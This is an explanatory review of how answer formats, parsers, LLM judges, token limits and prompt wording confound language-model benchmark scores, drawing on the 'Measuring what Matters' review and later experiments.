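# Measuring only the intended ability in language model benchmarks: answer formats, prompts and unrelated skills

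## What the recommendation asks and how one score mixes several abilities

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and to decide what to work on next. They mostly care about the score as a measure of some ability, such as reasoning or medical knowledge. But a model can only show that ability by doing a concrete task, and the task always requires other skills too. The model has to understand the question, follow the instructions and put its answer where the scoring program will find it. If it fails at any of these, it loses points even if it fully has the ability being tested.

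In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and made eight recommendations, one of which is to "measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". They describe a benchmark as a chain from a phenomenon, the ability or behaviour of interest, to a task that makes it concrete, a metric that turns the responses into a number, and a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only if the final answer equals the stored one. Anything other than the phenomenon that changes the score is a confounder.

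The vocabulary comes from psychology, where researchers have long had to test for things they cannot observe directly. Psychologists call the phenomenon being tested the construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about it. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) described two ways a test can fall short. It can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, or it can be so broad that differences in score partly reflect something else, which Messick called construct-irrelevant variance. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as when a test of subject knowledge requires so much reading that poor readers seem to know less than they do. Irrelevant easiness raises scores, as when the wording contains a clue or some test-takers already know a passage. Measuring "only the phenomenon" means removing irrelevant variance, and a benchmark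 could do that perfectly while still being far too narrow.

Messick also held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. The same reading demand can therefore be a flaw in a test of subject knowledge and legitimate in a test that predicts performance in a job full of reading. Similarly, a company that feeds a language model's output into other software has good reason to count a broken data format as a failure, but someone asking whether the model can reason does not. Messick called the question of what is irrelevant "tricky and contentious". His example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of "mathematical power" as American mathematics teachers had defined it.

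Where to draw the line depends partly on how one defines a construct. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts. Denny Borsboom holds that the ability must really exist in the test-taker and cause the score. Messick and Michael Kane ask only whether the evidence supports the conclusions that people draw from the score. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who started the discussion in 1955, defined a construct by its place in a network of relations to other constructs and to observable results. Freiesleben prefers this last account for language models because researchers don't have to prove that "reasoning" exists as a thing inside the model, but do have to say in advance what should correlate with what. Without some such statement, it is unclear what "only the phenomenon" includes. For example, researchers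 can't decide whether a benchmark should penalise a model for failing to cope with convoluted instructions unless someone has said whether reasoning includes that skill.

### The review

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six machine learning and language processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then reviewed those by hand and kept 445. To check the model's screening, the team sorted 50 random articles themselves. The model had kept eight of the nine articles the team included, along with two the team excluded.

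One expert read each article and filled in a codebook, a long questionnaire about the benchmark's phenomenon, task, metric and claims. For 46 randomly chosen papers a second expert did the same independently. Their mean agreement was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, a measure that discounts lucky matches:

kappa = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the share of papers on which the two reviewers agree and k is the number of possible answers. Random answering gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1, so 0.524 is moderate.

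Agreement varied widely around the average, depending on the question. It was 0.707 on the response format and 0.512 on the metric, under a fairly lenient rule. Reviewers could tick several options, and the team counted two sets of ticks as agreeing if their overlap (shared ticks divided by all ticks) was more than 0.3. On whether a paper defined its phenomenon, agreement was 0.073, hardly better than chance. The review's figures on formats are therefore more reliable than its figures on definitions.

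The authors acknowledge other limits. They looked only at leading conferences, so the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it stops in 2024. Most articles had only one reader.

### The three checks

Under "measure only the phenomenon", the review's checklist tells benchmark authors to do three things:

1. control for unrelated tasks that may affect the results;
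2. assess how format constraints affect performance;
3. validate any automated parsing of the output for accuracy, consistency and bias.

Unrelated tasks include recalling facts in a test of commonsense reasoning, or working out complex instructions, which can lower the scores of weaker models more than those of strong ones. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, acknowledge that isolating the phenomenon is harder than it sounds, and suggest comparing the score with a baseline that tests only the confounding part of the task. The problem is worst in base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. *Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests on such models, calls this the "instruction-following confound", because a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model reasoned badly or was only continuing the text. Training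 a model to follow instructions therefore helps control for this confound as well as improving the model, but it may not remove the confound entirely.

The check on format concerns rules about how the answer must look. Some benchmarks require a fixed syntax such as JSON, which puts data in braces with quoted labels so that software can read it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the press release for the review, describes a model that solves a logic puzzle but gets a complicated answer format wrong, and so appears less capable than it is. Bean and colleagues advise testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries, so that a syntax error is not counted as a failure to solve the puzzle.

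A parser is the program or model that extracts the final answer from a language model's finished response. When the parser misreads a correct answer, the score drops as if the tested model had been wrong. A parser that is itself a language model can also introduce its own biases.

Bean and colleagues put varying the prompt under a different recommendation, on building a representative dataset, rather than among these three checks. They suggest including reworded or rearranged items because models are sensitive to such changes. The logic is that any one phrasing is a sample from many possible phrasings, just as the items are a sample from many possible items. But if rewording a question lowers a model's score, something other than the phenomenon is affecting the result, so wording is a confounder too. Under error analysis, the checklist also says that authors should investigate whether a model's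 failures coincide with confounders. This can catch, after testing, the problems that the three checks try to prevent.

### How many benchmarks run the risk

The review's counts show roughly how often benchmarks use designs that can cause these problems. The last column of the table lists one way each design can introduce a confounder.

| Design choice | Used at least partly | Used exclusively | What else can move the score |
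|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 81.3% | 40.7% | A right answer in an unexpected form |
| Multiple choice | 40.0% | 18.5% | Lucky guesses |
| Short free response | 38.5% | 13.2% | Extra words around the answer |
| Structured formats such as JSON | 21.1% | 8.6% | Errors of syntax |
| LLM judge (a language model that decides whether a response is correct) | 17.1% | 3.1% | The judge's own mistakes |

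Nearly all of these benchmarks use the model's written output. In the codebook tallies, which add up to slightly more than 445, 422 benchmarks work this way and 32 need access to the model itself, for instance to the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. So a person or program usually has to read a response and decide what the model's answer was.

These figures measure exposure, not how often a score is actually wrong. The review's complete codebook, printed in its appendix, has entries for the response format, the metric, worked examples in the prompt, human baselines and much else. It has no entry for whether a benchmark's developers controlled for confounders by measuring the effect of a format, checking a parser or testing an unrelated skill separately. The closest entry is a free-text field for any evidence of validity the developers offered. A benchmark that requires strict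 JSON is therefore counted in the 21.1% whether or not its developers measured how much that requirement lowers scores.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a reasoning benchmark requires answers in JSON and marks an answer wrong if its parser cannot read it. Model A solves 80% of the items, but the parser can read only 75% of those answers. Model B solves 70% of the items, and the parser can read 98% of those answers.

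- Model A scores 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%.
- Model B scores 0.70 × 0.98 = 68.6%.

Model A is ten points better at reasoning than the other model, but its benchmark score is more than eight points lower. Anyone who sees only the scores will pick the wrong model for a job where reasoning matters but the answer format doesn't.

The multiplication is exact here because the 75% refers to the items that Model A solved. In practice, evaluators rarely have that number. If they test formatting separately, as Bean and colleagues advise, they get a rate for a different set of items. Multiplying that rate by the solving rate assumes that the two are independent, meaning that the model is just as likely to break the format on an item it has solved as on one it hasn't. This could easily be false. For example, hard problems may lead to longer answers, which leave more room for syntax errors.

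This assumption strongly affects the scores. Suppose Model A gives readable answers on 75% of all items. If every unreadable answer falls on an item it solved, it scores 55%. If the unreadable answers fall on unsolved items as far as possible, it scores 75%. Model B, with readable answers on 98% of all items, scores between 68% and 70%. Model A could therefore finish clearly ahead of Model B or clearly behind it with the same level of each skill.

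Psychometricians have formal models for combining abilities, and *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) sets out two of them in a study of planning. In a compensatory model the abilities add up before the sum becomes a probability, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. In a noncompensatory model each ability has its own probability of success, and the chance of a correct answer is the product. *A Multidimensional IRT Approach for Dynamically Monitoring Ability Growth*, which concerns human learners, writes each factor in that product as

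exp(α(θ − β)) / (1 + exp(α(θ − β)))

where θ is the learner's strength in the ability, β is the difficulty of the item, and α sets how steeply the chance of success rises with strength. A strict format fits the noncompensatory model well, since no amount of reasoning rescues an answer that the parser throws away. Missing knowledge may be a milder case, because a model that reasons well can sometimes work out a fact it doesn't have.

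Confounders can also inflate a score. In another invented example, two models take a test with four options per question. One knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, so it scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 70% on average. The other knows 65% and scores 65%, because it declines to answer when it doesn't know. Messick counted the propensity to guess as irrelevant variance because it can raise a score but has nothing to do with the construct. Controlling for confounders will therefore lower some scores.

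### Signs of mixing in the rankings of real models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for mixed abilities by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing how the benchmarks ranked them. If each benchmark measured only its intended ability, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a benchmark of refusing harmful requests, regardless of answer format. But format mattered more among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, where a regression of the similarity between rankings gave a coefficient of 0.275 for a shared scoring format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When the team distinguished only between LLM judges and all other scoring formats, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of a shared concept disappeared.

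Desai and colleagues also found this problem in their own data. On four benchmarks that apply exact matching to free responses, their rankings correlated at only 0.25 with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study, compared with 0.74 on ten other benchmarks. They attributed the low correlation to output formatting, since HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs did not. They dropped the four benchmarks. The comparison covered only three models, so the exact correlations deserve little weight.

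Another example is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. A typical item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct choice is that the question can't be answered. A model may pick John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. *BenchMIRT* (Allen Institute for AI, 2026), an analysis of 100 models, gives a correlation of 0.85 between BBQ scores and general reasoning, and of −0.06 between BBQ scores and safety. Those models all date from March 2025 or earlier. Desai and colleagues split their models into those from before and after October 2024, and report that their findings hold in both groups.

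Correlations like these need some care, because strong models tend to do well at everything, and Desai and colleagues did not remove this general factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that the abilities statistical methods extract from benchmark scores are often little more than proxies for model size, and proposes a statistical model that separates the two. Part of BBQ's correlation with reasoning may come from the general factor. Even so, a low BBQ score would remain weak evidence of bias. The rankings also cannot show by how many points a particular requirement lowers a particular model's score. Measuring that requires testing the same model on the same items with and without the requirement.

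## How output formats and answer parsing change scores

To find out what a format costs, researchers give one model the same items twice, once with free-form answers and once with the required format, and subtract:

format cost = accuracy with free-form answers − accuracy with the required format

A model that solves 80% of a set of problems in plain text and 72% in JSON scores eight percentage points lower because of the format. Three failures can contribute to this drop. The model may reason worse when it has to produce JSON. It may reason equally well but make syntax errors. Or it may give a correct answer in valid JSON that is marked wrong, because the parser extracts the wrong text or the matching rule doesn't treat the answer as equal to the stored one. The difference between the two scores doesn't show how much each failure contributes, and fixing one may not fix the others.

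### Formats that leave no room for reasoning

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models that are now long out of date, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. The models answered in free text, in a format they were instructed to use, in a "JSON mode" that makes the provider's software return valid JSON, or in free text that was converted afterwards. A language model extracted the final answers, to limit parser errors. Scores on reasoning tasks mostly fell as the format became stricter. JSON mode raised scores on some classification tasks, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers.

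Two of the drops had different causes. In one task, which was to join the last letters of a list of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response. A language model generates text from left to right and can't revise earlier text, so the answer came before the reasoning that should have produced it.

The other drop, one of the largest in the paper, was for Claude 3 Haiku on GSM8K. It scored 86.5% in free text and 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON, but 23.4% when the prompt also prescribed the fields. Tam and colleagues report parsing errors in 60% of responses in this last setting, which is nearly the size of the drop. Broken syntax therefore probably caused most of the drop, which makes it weak evidence about reasoning. Tam and colleagues argued that parsing errors were not the main cause overall, and they had good evidence for other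 models. For example, LLaMA 3 8B lost 38 points on the last-letter task with parsing errors in only 0.15% of responses.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) made GPT-4o-mini answer hard maths problems through a function call, a structured message meant for other software. The responses became less than half as long, which left less room for reasoning, and accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. A benchmark that asks for only a final answer in JSON may therefore be testing whether a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning.

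### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Most structured formats do leave a field for reasoning, and researchers disagree about why scores still fall. One suspect is constrained decoding. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the syntax and rescales the rest:

p′(t) = p(t) / S if token t is allowed, and 0 otherwise

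Here p(t) is the model's own probability for the token and S is the sum of the probabilities of all allowed tokens. The output always follows the syntax, as long as it isn't cut off before the end. But the filter checks only one token at a time, so it can make the model produce text that it would hardly ever have written otherwise.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of this filter from that of asking for a format in the prompt. They tested ten models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. They gave credit for a correct answer even if the response broke the format, so the drop in scores they measured mostly excludes syntax errors.

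The significance test was McNemar's, which looks only at items where the two conditions give different results. If the format has no effect, such an item is as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so a lopsided split is evidence of an effect. Of 144 comparisons on the six open-weight models (models that anyone can download), 76 were significant, and 72 of those were losses. All six models lost accuracy on average, by between 0.9 and 6.6 points when the prompt merely asked for a format. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, gained one to three points on average. Much of that gain came from the logic puzzles, where the template seems to have helped GPT-5.4 nano and Grok work through the clues more reliably.

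Most of the loss in the open-weight models came from asking for a format, which lowered scores by 3.9 points on average. Constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues suggest that the request changes how much the model writes before it answers. Structured responses were usually shorter than free-form ones, and correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length had changed most.

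Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion from three open-weight models and 200 GSM8K problems:

| Model | Free-form | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Verma blames decoding, but the evidence comes mainly from one model. The other two scored higher with enforced JSON than with free text. Lee and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on maths under constrained XML, where it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". Constrained JSON did not lower its score. Together, the results suggest that enforcement usually does little harm but can cause severe losses for a particular pairing of model and syntax.

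The two studies do conflict on how asking for JSON affects scores. Both tested Qwen3-8B, and asking it for JSON lowered its score by about nine points on Lee and colleagues' competition maths but raised it by four on Verma's grade-school problems. The difficulty of the problems is an obvious possible explanation. It might also explain why Yuan and colleagues (2026), as Fan reports, found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios using causal inference. Fan considers this result consistent with the small effects in his own tests on easy problems.

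### Why a format test on easy items can mislead

Bean and colleagues advise testing formatting skill separately. The easiest way would be to add the format to items that the model can certainly solve and measure how much accuracy falls, but this can miss a drop on harder items. In Fan's results, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 96% on GSM8K both in free text and in JSON, so a test on these items would show no drop. On the hardest level of a competition maths set, it scored 88.7% in free text and 52.5% with the same JSON format.

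The JSON prompt was also much longer than the free-form prompt, at 1,774 characters against 82. It asked for a statement of the problem, the known values, the approach, every step with a verification, and the final answer. These extra demands could have lowered the score even without the JSON syntax, so Fan added a 1,280-character control prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. Haiku scored 80.7% with it. By this estimate, the longer instructions account for 8 points of the loss and the JSON format for the other 28.

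But most of those 28 points were lost to a token limit rather than to weaker reasoning. Fan limited responses to 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49% of Haiku's JSON responses, and nearly all of those counted as wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0% in JSON, less than five points below free text and slightly above the prose control at the original limit. The prose control matches the content of the instructions but not the length of the answers, so isolating the effect of the syntax would require running both conditions with a limit high enough for responses to finish.

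Truncation can also be hard to notice. Fan reports no parsing failures, even though half of these responses broke off early. This is probably because a fallback rule takes the last number in the response when the JSON is unreadable, and an unfinished calculation nearly always contains a number. Verma recommends reporting the share of responses that hit the limit. Raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens, with no other change, raised Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score from 51.6% to 93.2%. In an early run of the format experiment, Verma's free-form score for the same model was 27% because its long reasoning ran into the limit. The low score looked like a large format effect until Verma switched the reasoning mode off.

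The token limit also helps to explain why Lee and colleagues found almost no drop in score for the same Haiku model. They allowed 8,192 tokens, their JSON had only a reasoning field and an answer field, and their maths problems were not all from the hardest level. Fan's data also support this explanation. With a single reasoning field in place of the elaborate form, Haiku scored 90.3% on the hard problems, slightly better than in free text.

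Truncation doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's fall from 62.3% to 34.3% on the hard problems, since none of its responses hit the length limit and raising the limit barely helped. The model also lost more as the form became more complex. Fan's explanation is that a model near the limit of its ability has no capacity to spare for the format.

It is less clear whether stronger models also lose accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost nothing with the elaborate form in its first run, scoring 93%, but scored 60% and 63% in two later runs. Fan attributes this to changes on the provider's servers, which outsiders can't check, and Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the study, scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON on 133 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. With JSON, ten answers went from right to wrong and three from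 wrong to right. Thirteen tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that JSON lowers the model's score.

Measuring a model's ability to follow the answer format separately is still useful, but the result applies only to that test's items, format and token limit. To correct a benchmark score, evaluators need to know how much the format lowers scores on the benchmark's own items.

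### When the parser or the matching rule is wrong

Scoring the same text in different ways gives the most direct evidence of parser error. Verma generated one set of GSM8K answers with Qwen3-8B and scored it with three plausible extraction rules. Taking the last number in the response gave a score of 90.4%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.9%. A rule that matched phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equation gave 54.6%, because it often extracted a number from the middle of the calculation.

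In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured such errors across 36 open-weight models and 15 tasks. They told each model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer, which they extracted with a fixed text pattern and checked against the reference answer. They compared the resulting score with the verdicts of a large language model that saw the question, the response and the reference answer. They divided the difference into parsing errors, where the pattern found no answer, and matching errors, where it found one but the comparison with the reference went wrong.

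| Model and task type | Change in accuracy | From parsing | From matching | Change in rank among 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, maths | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B, answers from a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | down 2.1 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |

Parser errors distort a comparison when they affect some models more than others. Qwen-3 32B followed the instruction almost perfectly on multiple choice and still fell nearly 18 places in the ranking. Exact matching can mark a correct letter wrong because of a few extra words next to it, and a check that counts only unreadable responses would have missed nearly all of this loss. Gemma-3 27B lost even more points on questions about a passage but hardly moved in the ranking, because most other models lost a similar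 amount.

Parsing errors can also affect some languages more than others. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten other languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. The standard parser deleted commas and treated every full stop as a decimal point, so it read "2.000", a way of writing two thousand in French, as 2. Correcting the parser for French numbers raised GPT-5's French score by about ten points. Most of the remaining gap disappeared when the team also corrected faulty questions and translations, so the original scores had exaggerated the model's weakness at maths in French.

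A parser can even make a format appear to lower scores when it doesn't. When Lee and colleagues scored maths answers with fixed rules, they measured an average loss of 10.1 points from formatting. With an LLM judge, the loss shrank to 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent loss was parser error. The rules had missed 3.3% of free-text answers that the judge accepted, compared with 10.5% in Markdown.

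### Retries and reformatting

Bean and colleagues suggest allowing one retry when a model's output is invalid. If a model produces valid JSON 75% of the time and each attempt is independent, one retry raises this to 1 − 0.25², or about 94%. But the second attempt may contain a different answer. Tam and colleagues instead asked Claude 3 Haiku to rewrite the faulty output, which raised scores in JSON and YAML, another structured format. This kind of repair keeps the original answer unless the repairing model also corrects the reasoning.

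Neither method helps if the format has already made the reasoning worse. In the six open-weight models that Lee and colleagues tested, constrained decoding raised the share of valid responses from 56% to 92%. But accuracy, counting correct answers in any form, stayed well below what the models achieved with free-form responses.

Fixing the syntax may also recover fewer points than expected. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of whether a model calls the right software function with the right arguments. Enforcing the format raised valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. If enforcement left the other calls unchanged, about 35% of the repaired calls were correct, compared with 62% of the calls that were already valid. Because bad syntax and wrong answers tended to occur together, multiplying a solving rate by a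 separately measured formatting rate would have given the wrong score.

Letting the model answer freely and reformatting the answer afterwards addresses both problems, because the model doesn't have to follow the format while it reasons. Tam and colleagues found that this gave nearly the same scores as free text, apart from some conversion errors by LLaMA 3 8B. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it did significantly better than the one-step method in 42 of 72 comparisons and worse in two. Letting the model reason at length in a hidden scratchpad before it writes the formatted answer did better in 43 but worse in 11.

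On the science questions, however, the two-step method's reformatted answers from Qwen3-8B and OLMo 3.1 32B scored seven to eight points higher than free-form answers. Converting an answer shouldn't make it more accurate. Either the second step solved some questions again, which inflates the model's score, or the parser had missed correct answers in the free text, which means the original estimate of how much formatting lowers scores was too low. Evaluators can tell which happened by checking whether the answer changed in a sample of conversions.

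### LLM judges and their own errors

An LLM judge can compare a free-form answer with the reference, so the tested model doesn't need to follow a strict format. But the judge also affects the score, so it needs validation too. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had 11 people label a sample of responses, and the 3,212 labels agreed with their large judge 97.5% of the time. That is accurate enough to detect scoring errors of 20 or 30 points, but not to settle a one-point difference between two models, especially if most of the remaining errors affect only one of them.

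Replacing a parser with a judge can make scoring worse. Smaller judges varied widely in how often they agreed with the large one. On ASDiv, a set of school maths problems, the fixed text pattern agreed with the large judge on 89.2% of responses. JudgeLM 33B, a model trained for judging, agreed on only 51.2%, while a small classifier that the team trained for this purpose agreed on 95.1%.

LLM judges are also sensitive to the wording of their instructions. Hua and colleagues recommend them to make benchmark scores less sensitive to prompts, but this only helps if the judges are not too sensitive themselves. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models rate the correctness of answers against a reference from 1 to 5, using five instructions with the same meaning. Agreement across wordings, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and about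 0 is chance), averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.20 for a Qwen3 model to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. Repeating an identical prompt gave 0.89 across the models, so random variation explains little of the disagreement. The five-point scale exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a change from 4 to 5 counts as disagreement even if both ratings mean "correct".

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, dealt with random variation more directly. They gave 25 judges the same items under identical and under reworded instructions, and subtracted one rate of agreement from the other:

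effect of rewording = agreement across wordings − agreement on repetition

The effect was −5.7 percentage points for yes-or-no verdicts on whether a statement is true, and −18.1 points for ratings of a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. None of the four tasks involves matching an answer to a reference, so these figures don't apply directly to benchmark scoring. They are still a reason to ask a judge for a simple verdict of right or wrong.

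Combining verdicts from several wordings also helps. Subasic and colleagues tested this with five prompts. A selective version achieved 86% of the full version's robustness at about twice the cost of a single prompt, instead of five times. But a judge can be consistently wrong, so evaluators still need human labels. In a study of how much formats lower scores, the labelled sample should include responses in every format compared, since a judge that is more lenient towards one format would distort the result, just as Lee and colleagues' first parser did.

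## How prompt wording and layout change scores

Evaluators insert each benchmark item into a prompt template, which fixes the wording and layout around it. One template may put "Question:" before the item and another "QUESTION -". Any effect of this choice on a score is irrelevant variance. Early experiments found very large effects, but later ones suggest that poor scoring caused some of them. The size of the remaining effect depends on whether one looks at a model's average score, its rank or its answers to single questions.

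### The search for the best and worst layout

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied the layout of prompts without changing the words. The models it tested are now obsolete, but researchers still use its measure of how much layout changes scores.

They began with a grammar, a set of rules that generates plausible templates. A template consists of fields, each typically with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The rules can change the separators, capitalization, characters between fields and labels of answer options, for example from (A) to [I], but they can't replace a descriptor with another word. Two templates are equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors, so "Passage: {text} || Answer: {text}" is equivalent to "PASSAGE - {text} || ANSWER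 - {text}".

The spread compares the best and worst of these templates for one model on one task:

spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

Measuring it exactly would mean running every template on every item. Improving a template step by step doesn't find the extremes either. Over two successive small edits, accuracy moved steadily in one direction in only about a third of cases, as often as it would by chance. Sclar and colleagues' program, FormatSpread, instead uses Thompson sampling, a way of dividing a limited number of trials among options of unknown quality:

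1. The program draws a random set of equivalent templates. For each one it keeps a probability distribution over the template's true accuracy, Beta(α + S, β + N − S), where N is the number of items tried so far, S is the number of correct answers, and α and β encode the initial guess.
2. It draws one random value from each distribution and picks the template with the highest value.
3. It runs this template on a small batch of new items, for example 20, and updates N and S.
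4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has spent half the budget. Bad templates soon stop producing high values, so most trials go to the likely winners.
5. It spends the other half looking for the worst template, by picking the lowest value each time, and keeps the results it already has.

With 320 templates and 51,200 trials, this came within one point of the true spread, while dividing the trials evenly came within four.

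The experiments covered 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks and used three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon 7B, and GPT-3.5. With ten templates per task, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points. One task was sorting short passages by type of stereotype (gender, profession, race or religion). Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy on it from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the prompt with colons must have pushed the model towards wrong options.

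Changing the layout could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one template, there was a 14.1% chance that it trailed by at least two points with another. In 76% of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant.

GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2 when tested with 320 templates instead of ten. Adding templates can widen the spread but never narrow it, and going from ten to 20 would widen it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. LLaMA-2-70B is a fairer comparison because it was also tested with 320 templates. Its median spread was 17.1 points, although the team scored the two models differently.

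### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of this sensitivity comes from scoring methods that miss correct answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions was log-likelihood scoring, in which the model writes nothing and the option it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. In the alternative method, the model wrote an answer and an LLM judge marked it.

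On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005, or from 28 points to half a point. To see whether rankings also became more stable, Hua and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

Here K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks under two templates. Averaged over all pairs of templates, ρ rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. With four models, swapping two models with adjacent ranks lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8, so an average of 0.92 means that most pairs of templates gave exactly the same order.

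However, the judged models in this comparison write an answer and the others don't, so the writing may have helped more than the judge. A good parser might have done nearly as well on the same responses. The free-response benchmarks are a cleaner test, since both methods score written answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, matching rules that recognise equivalent expressions gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, the correlation was 0.59 with the conventional score, which counts shared words, and 0.87 with the judge. Crude rules therefore exaggerate sensitivity, but using a judge isn't the only way to fix this.

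Better scoring doesn't remove all of the effect of prompt wording and layout. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation for the four open models reached only 0.50 when the judge scored the answers. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of these questions under all twelve templates. The model was right every time or wrong every time on only 52% of the questions, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. Log-likelihood scoring can't have caused these changes, because people were reading written answers. The average score stayed stable because gains and losses largely cancelled out.

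Log-likelihood scoring is also sensitive to the wording of the answer options. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained English and Spanish models on the same text, in the original and in translation, so that they should have learned the same facts. The English models still led by 2.7 to 3.8 points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The team's method, ParaEval, adds about five paraphrases of every option and scores each option by its most probable version:

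option score = highest log P(version | question)

This reduced the gap to about half a point. The team also compared two English models, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text translated into Spanish and back. Their gap on ARC-Easy shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, the ordinary model's 4.4-point lead became a 1.3-point lead for the model trained on translated text. All of this assumes that translation preserved the knowledge in the text. If it didn't, part of the original gap was a real difference that ParaEval fails to measure.

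### Average scores of newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests six open-weight models and two leading commercial models of 2025 on popular benchmark items altered in ways that keep the correct answer the same. Log-likelihood scoring can't explain the results, because the multiple-choice tests ask the model to write the letter of its answer. The table gives some of the losses, in percentage points, from the original prompt to the worst variant of each type, averaged over six benchmarks.

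| Model | Typos, spacing and other word changes | Stray characters around the prompt | Added text, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The largest loss, about 21 points, was for a small model and one type of change. The commercial models lost less on average, but typos and similar changes lowered their scores about as much as the open models' scores. These are worst cases, so a typical variant lowers scores less. Most benchmarks also contain few typos, so the paraphrase column best shows the effect of an ordinary change of wording, and only GPT-5 lost much in that column.

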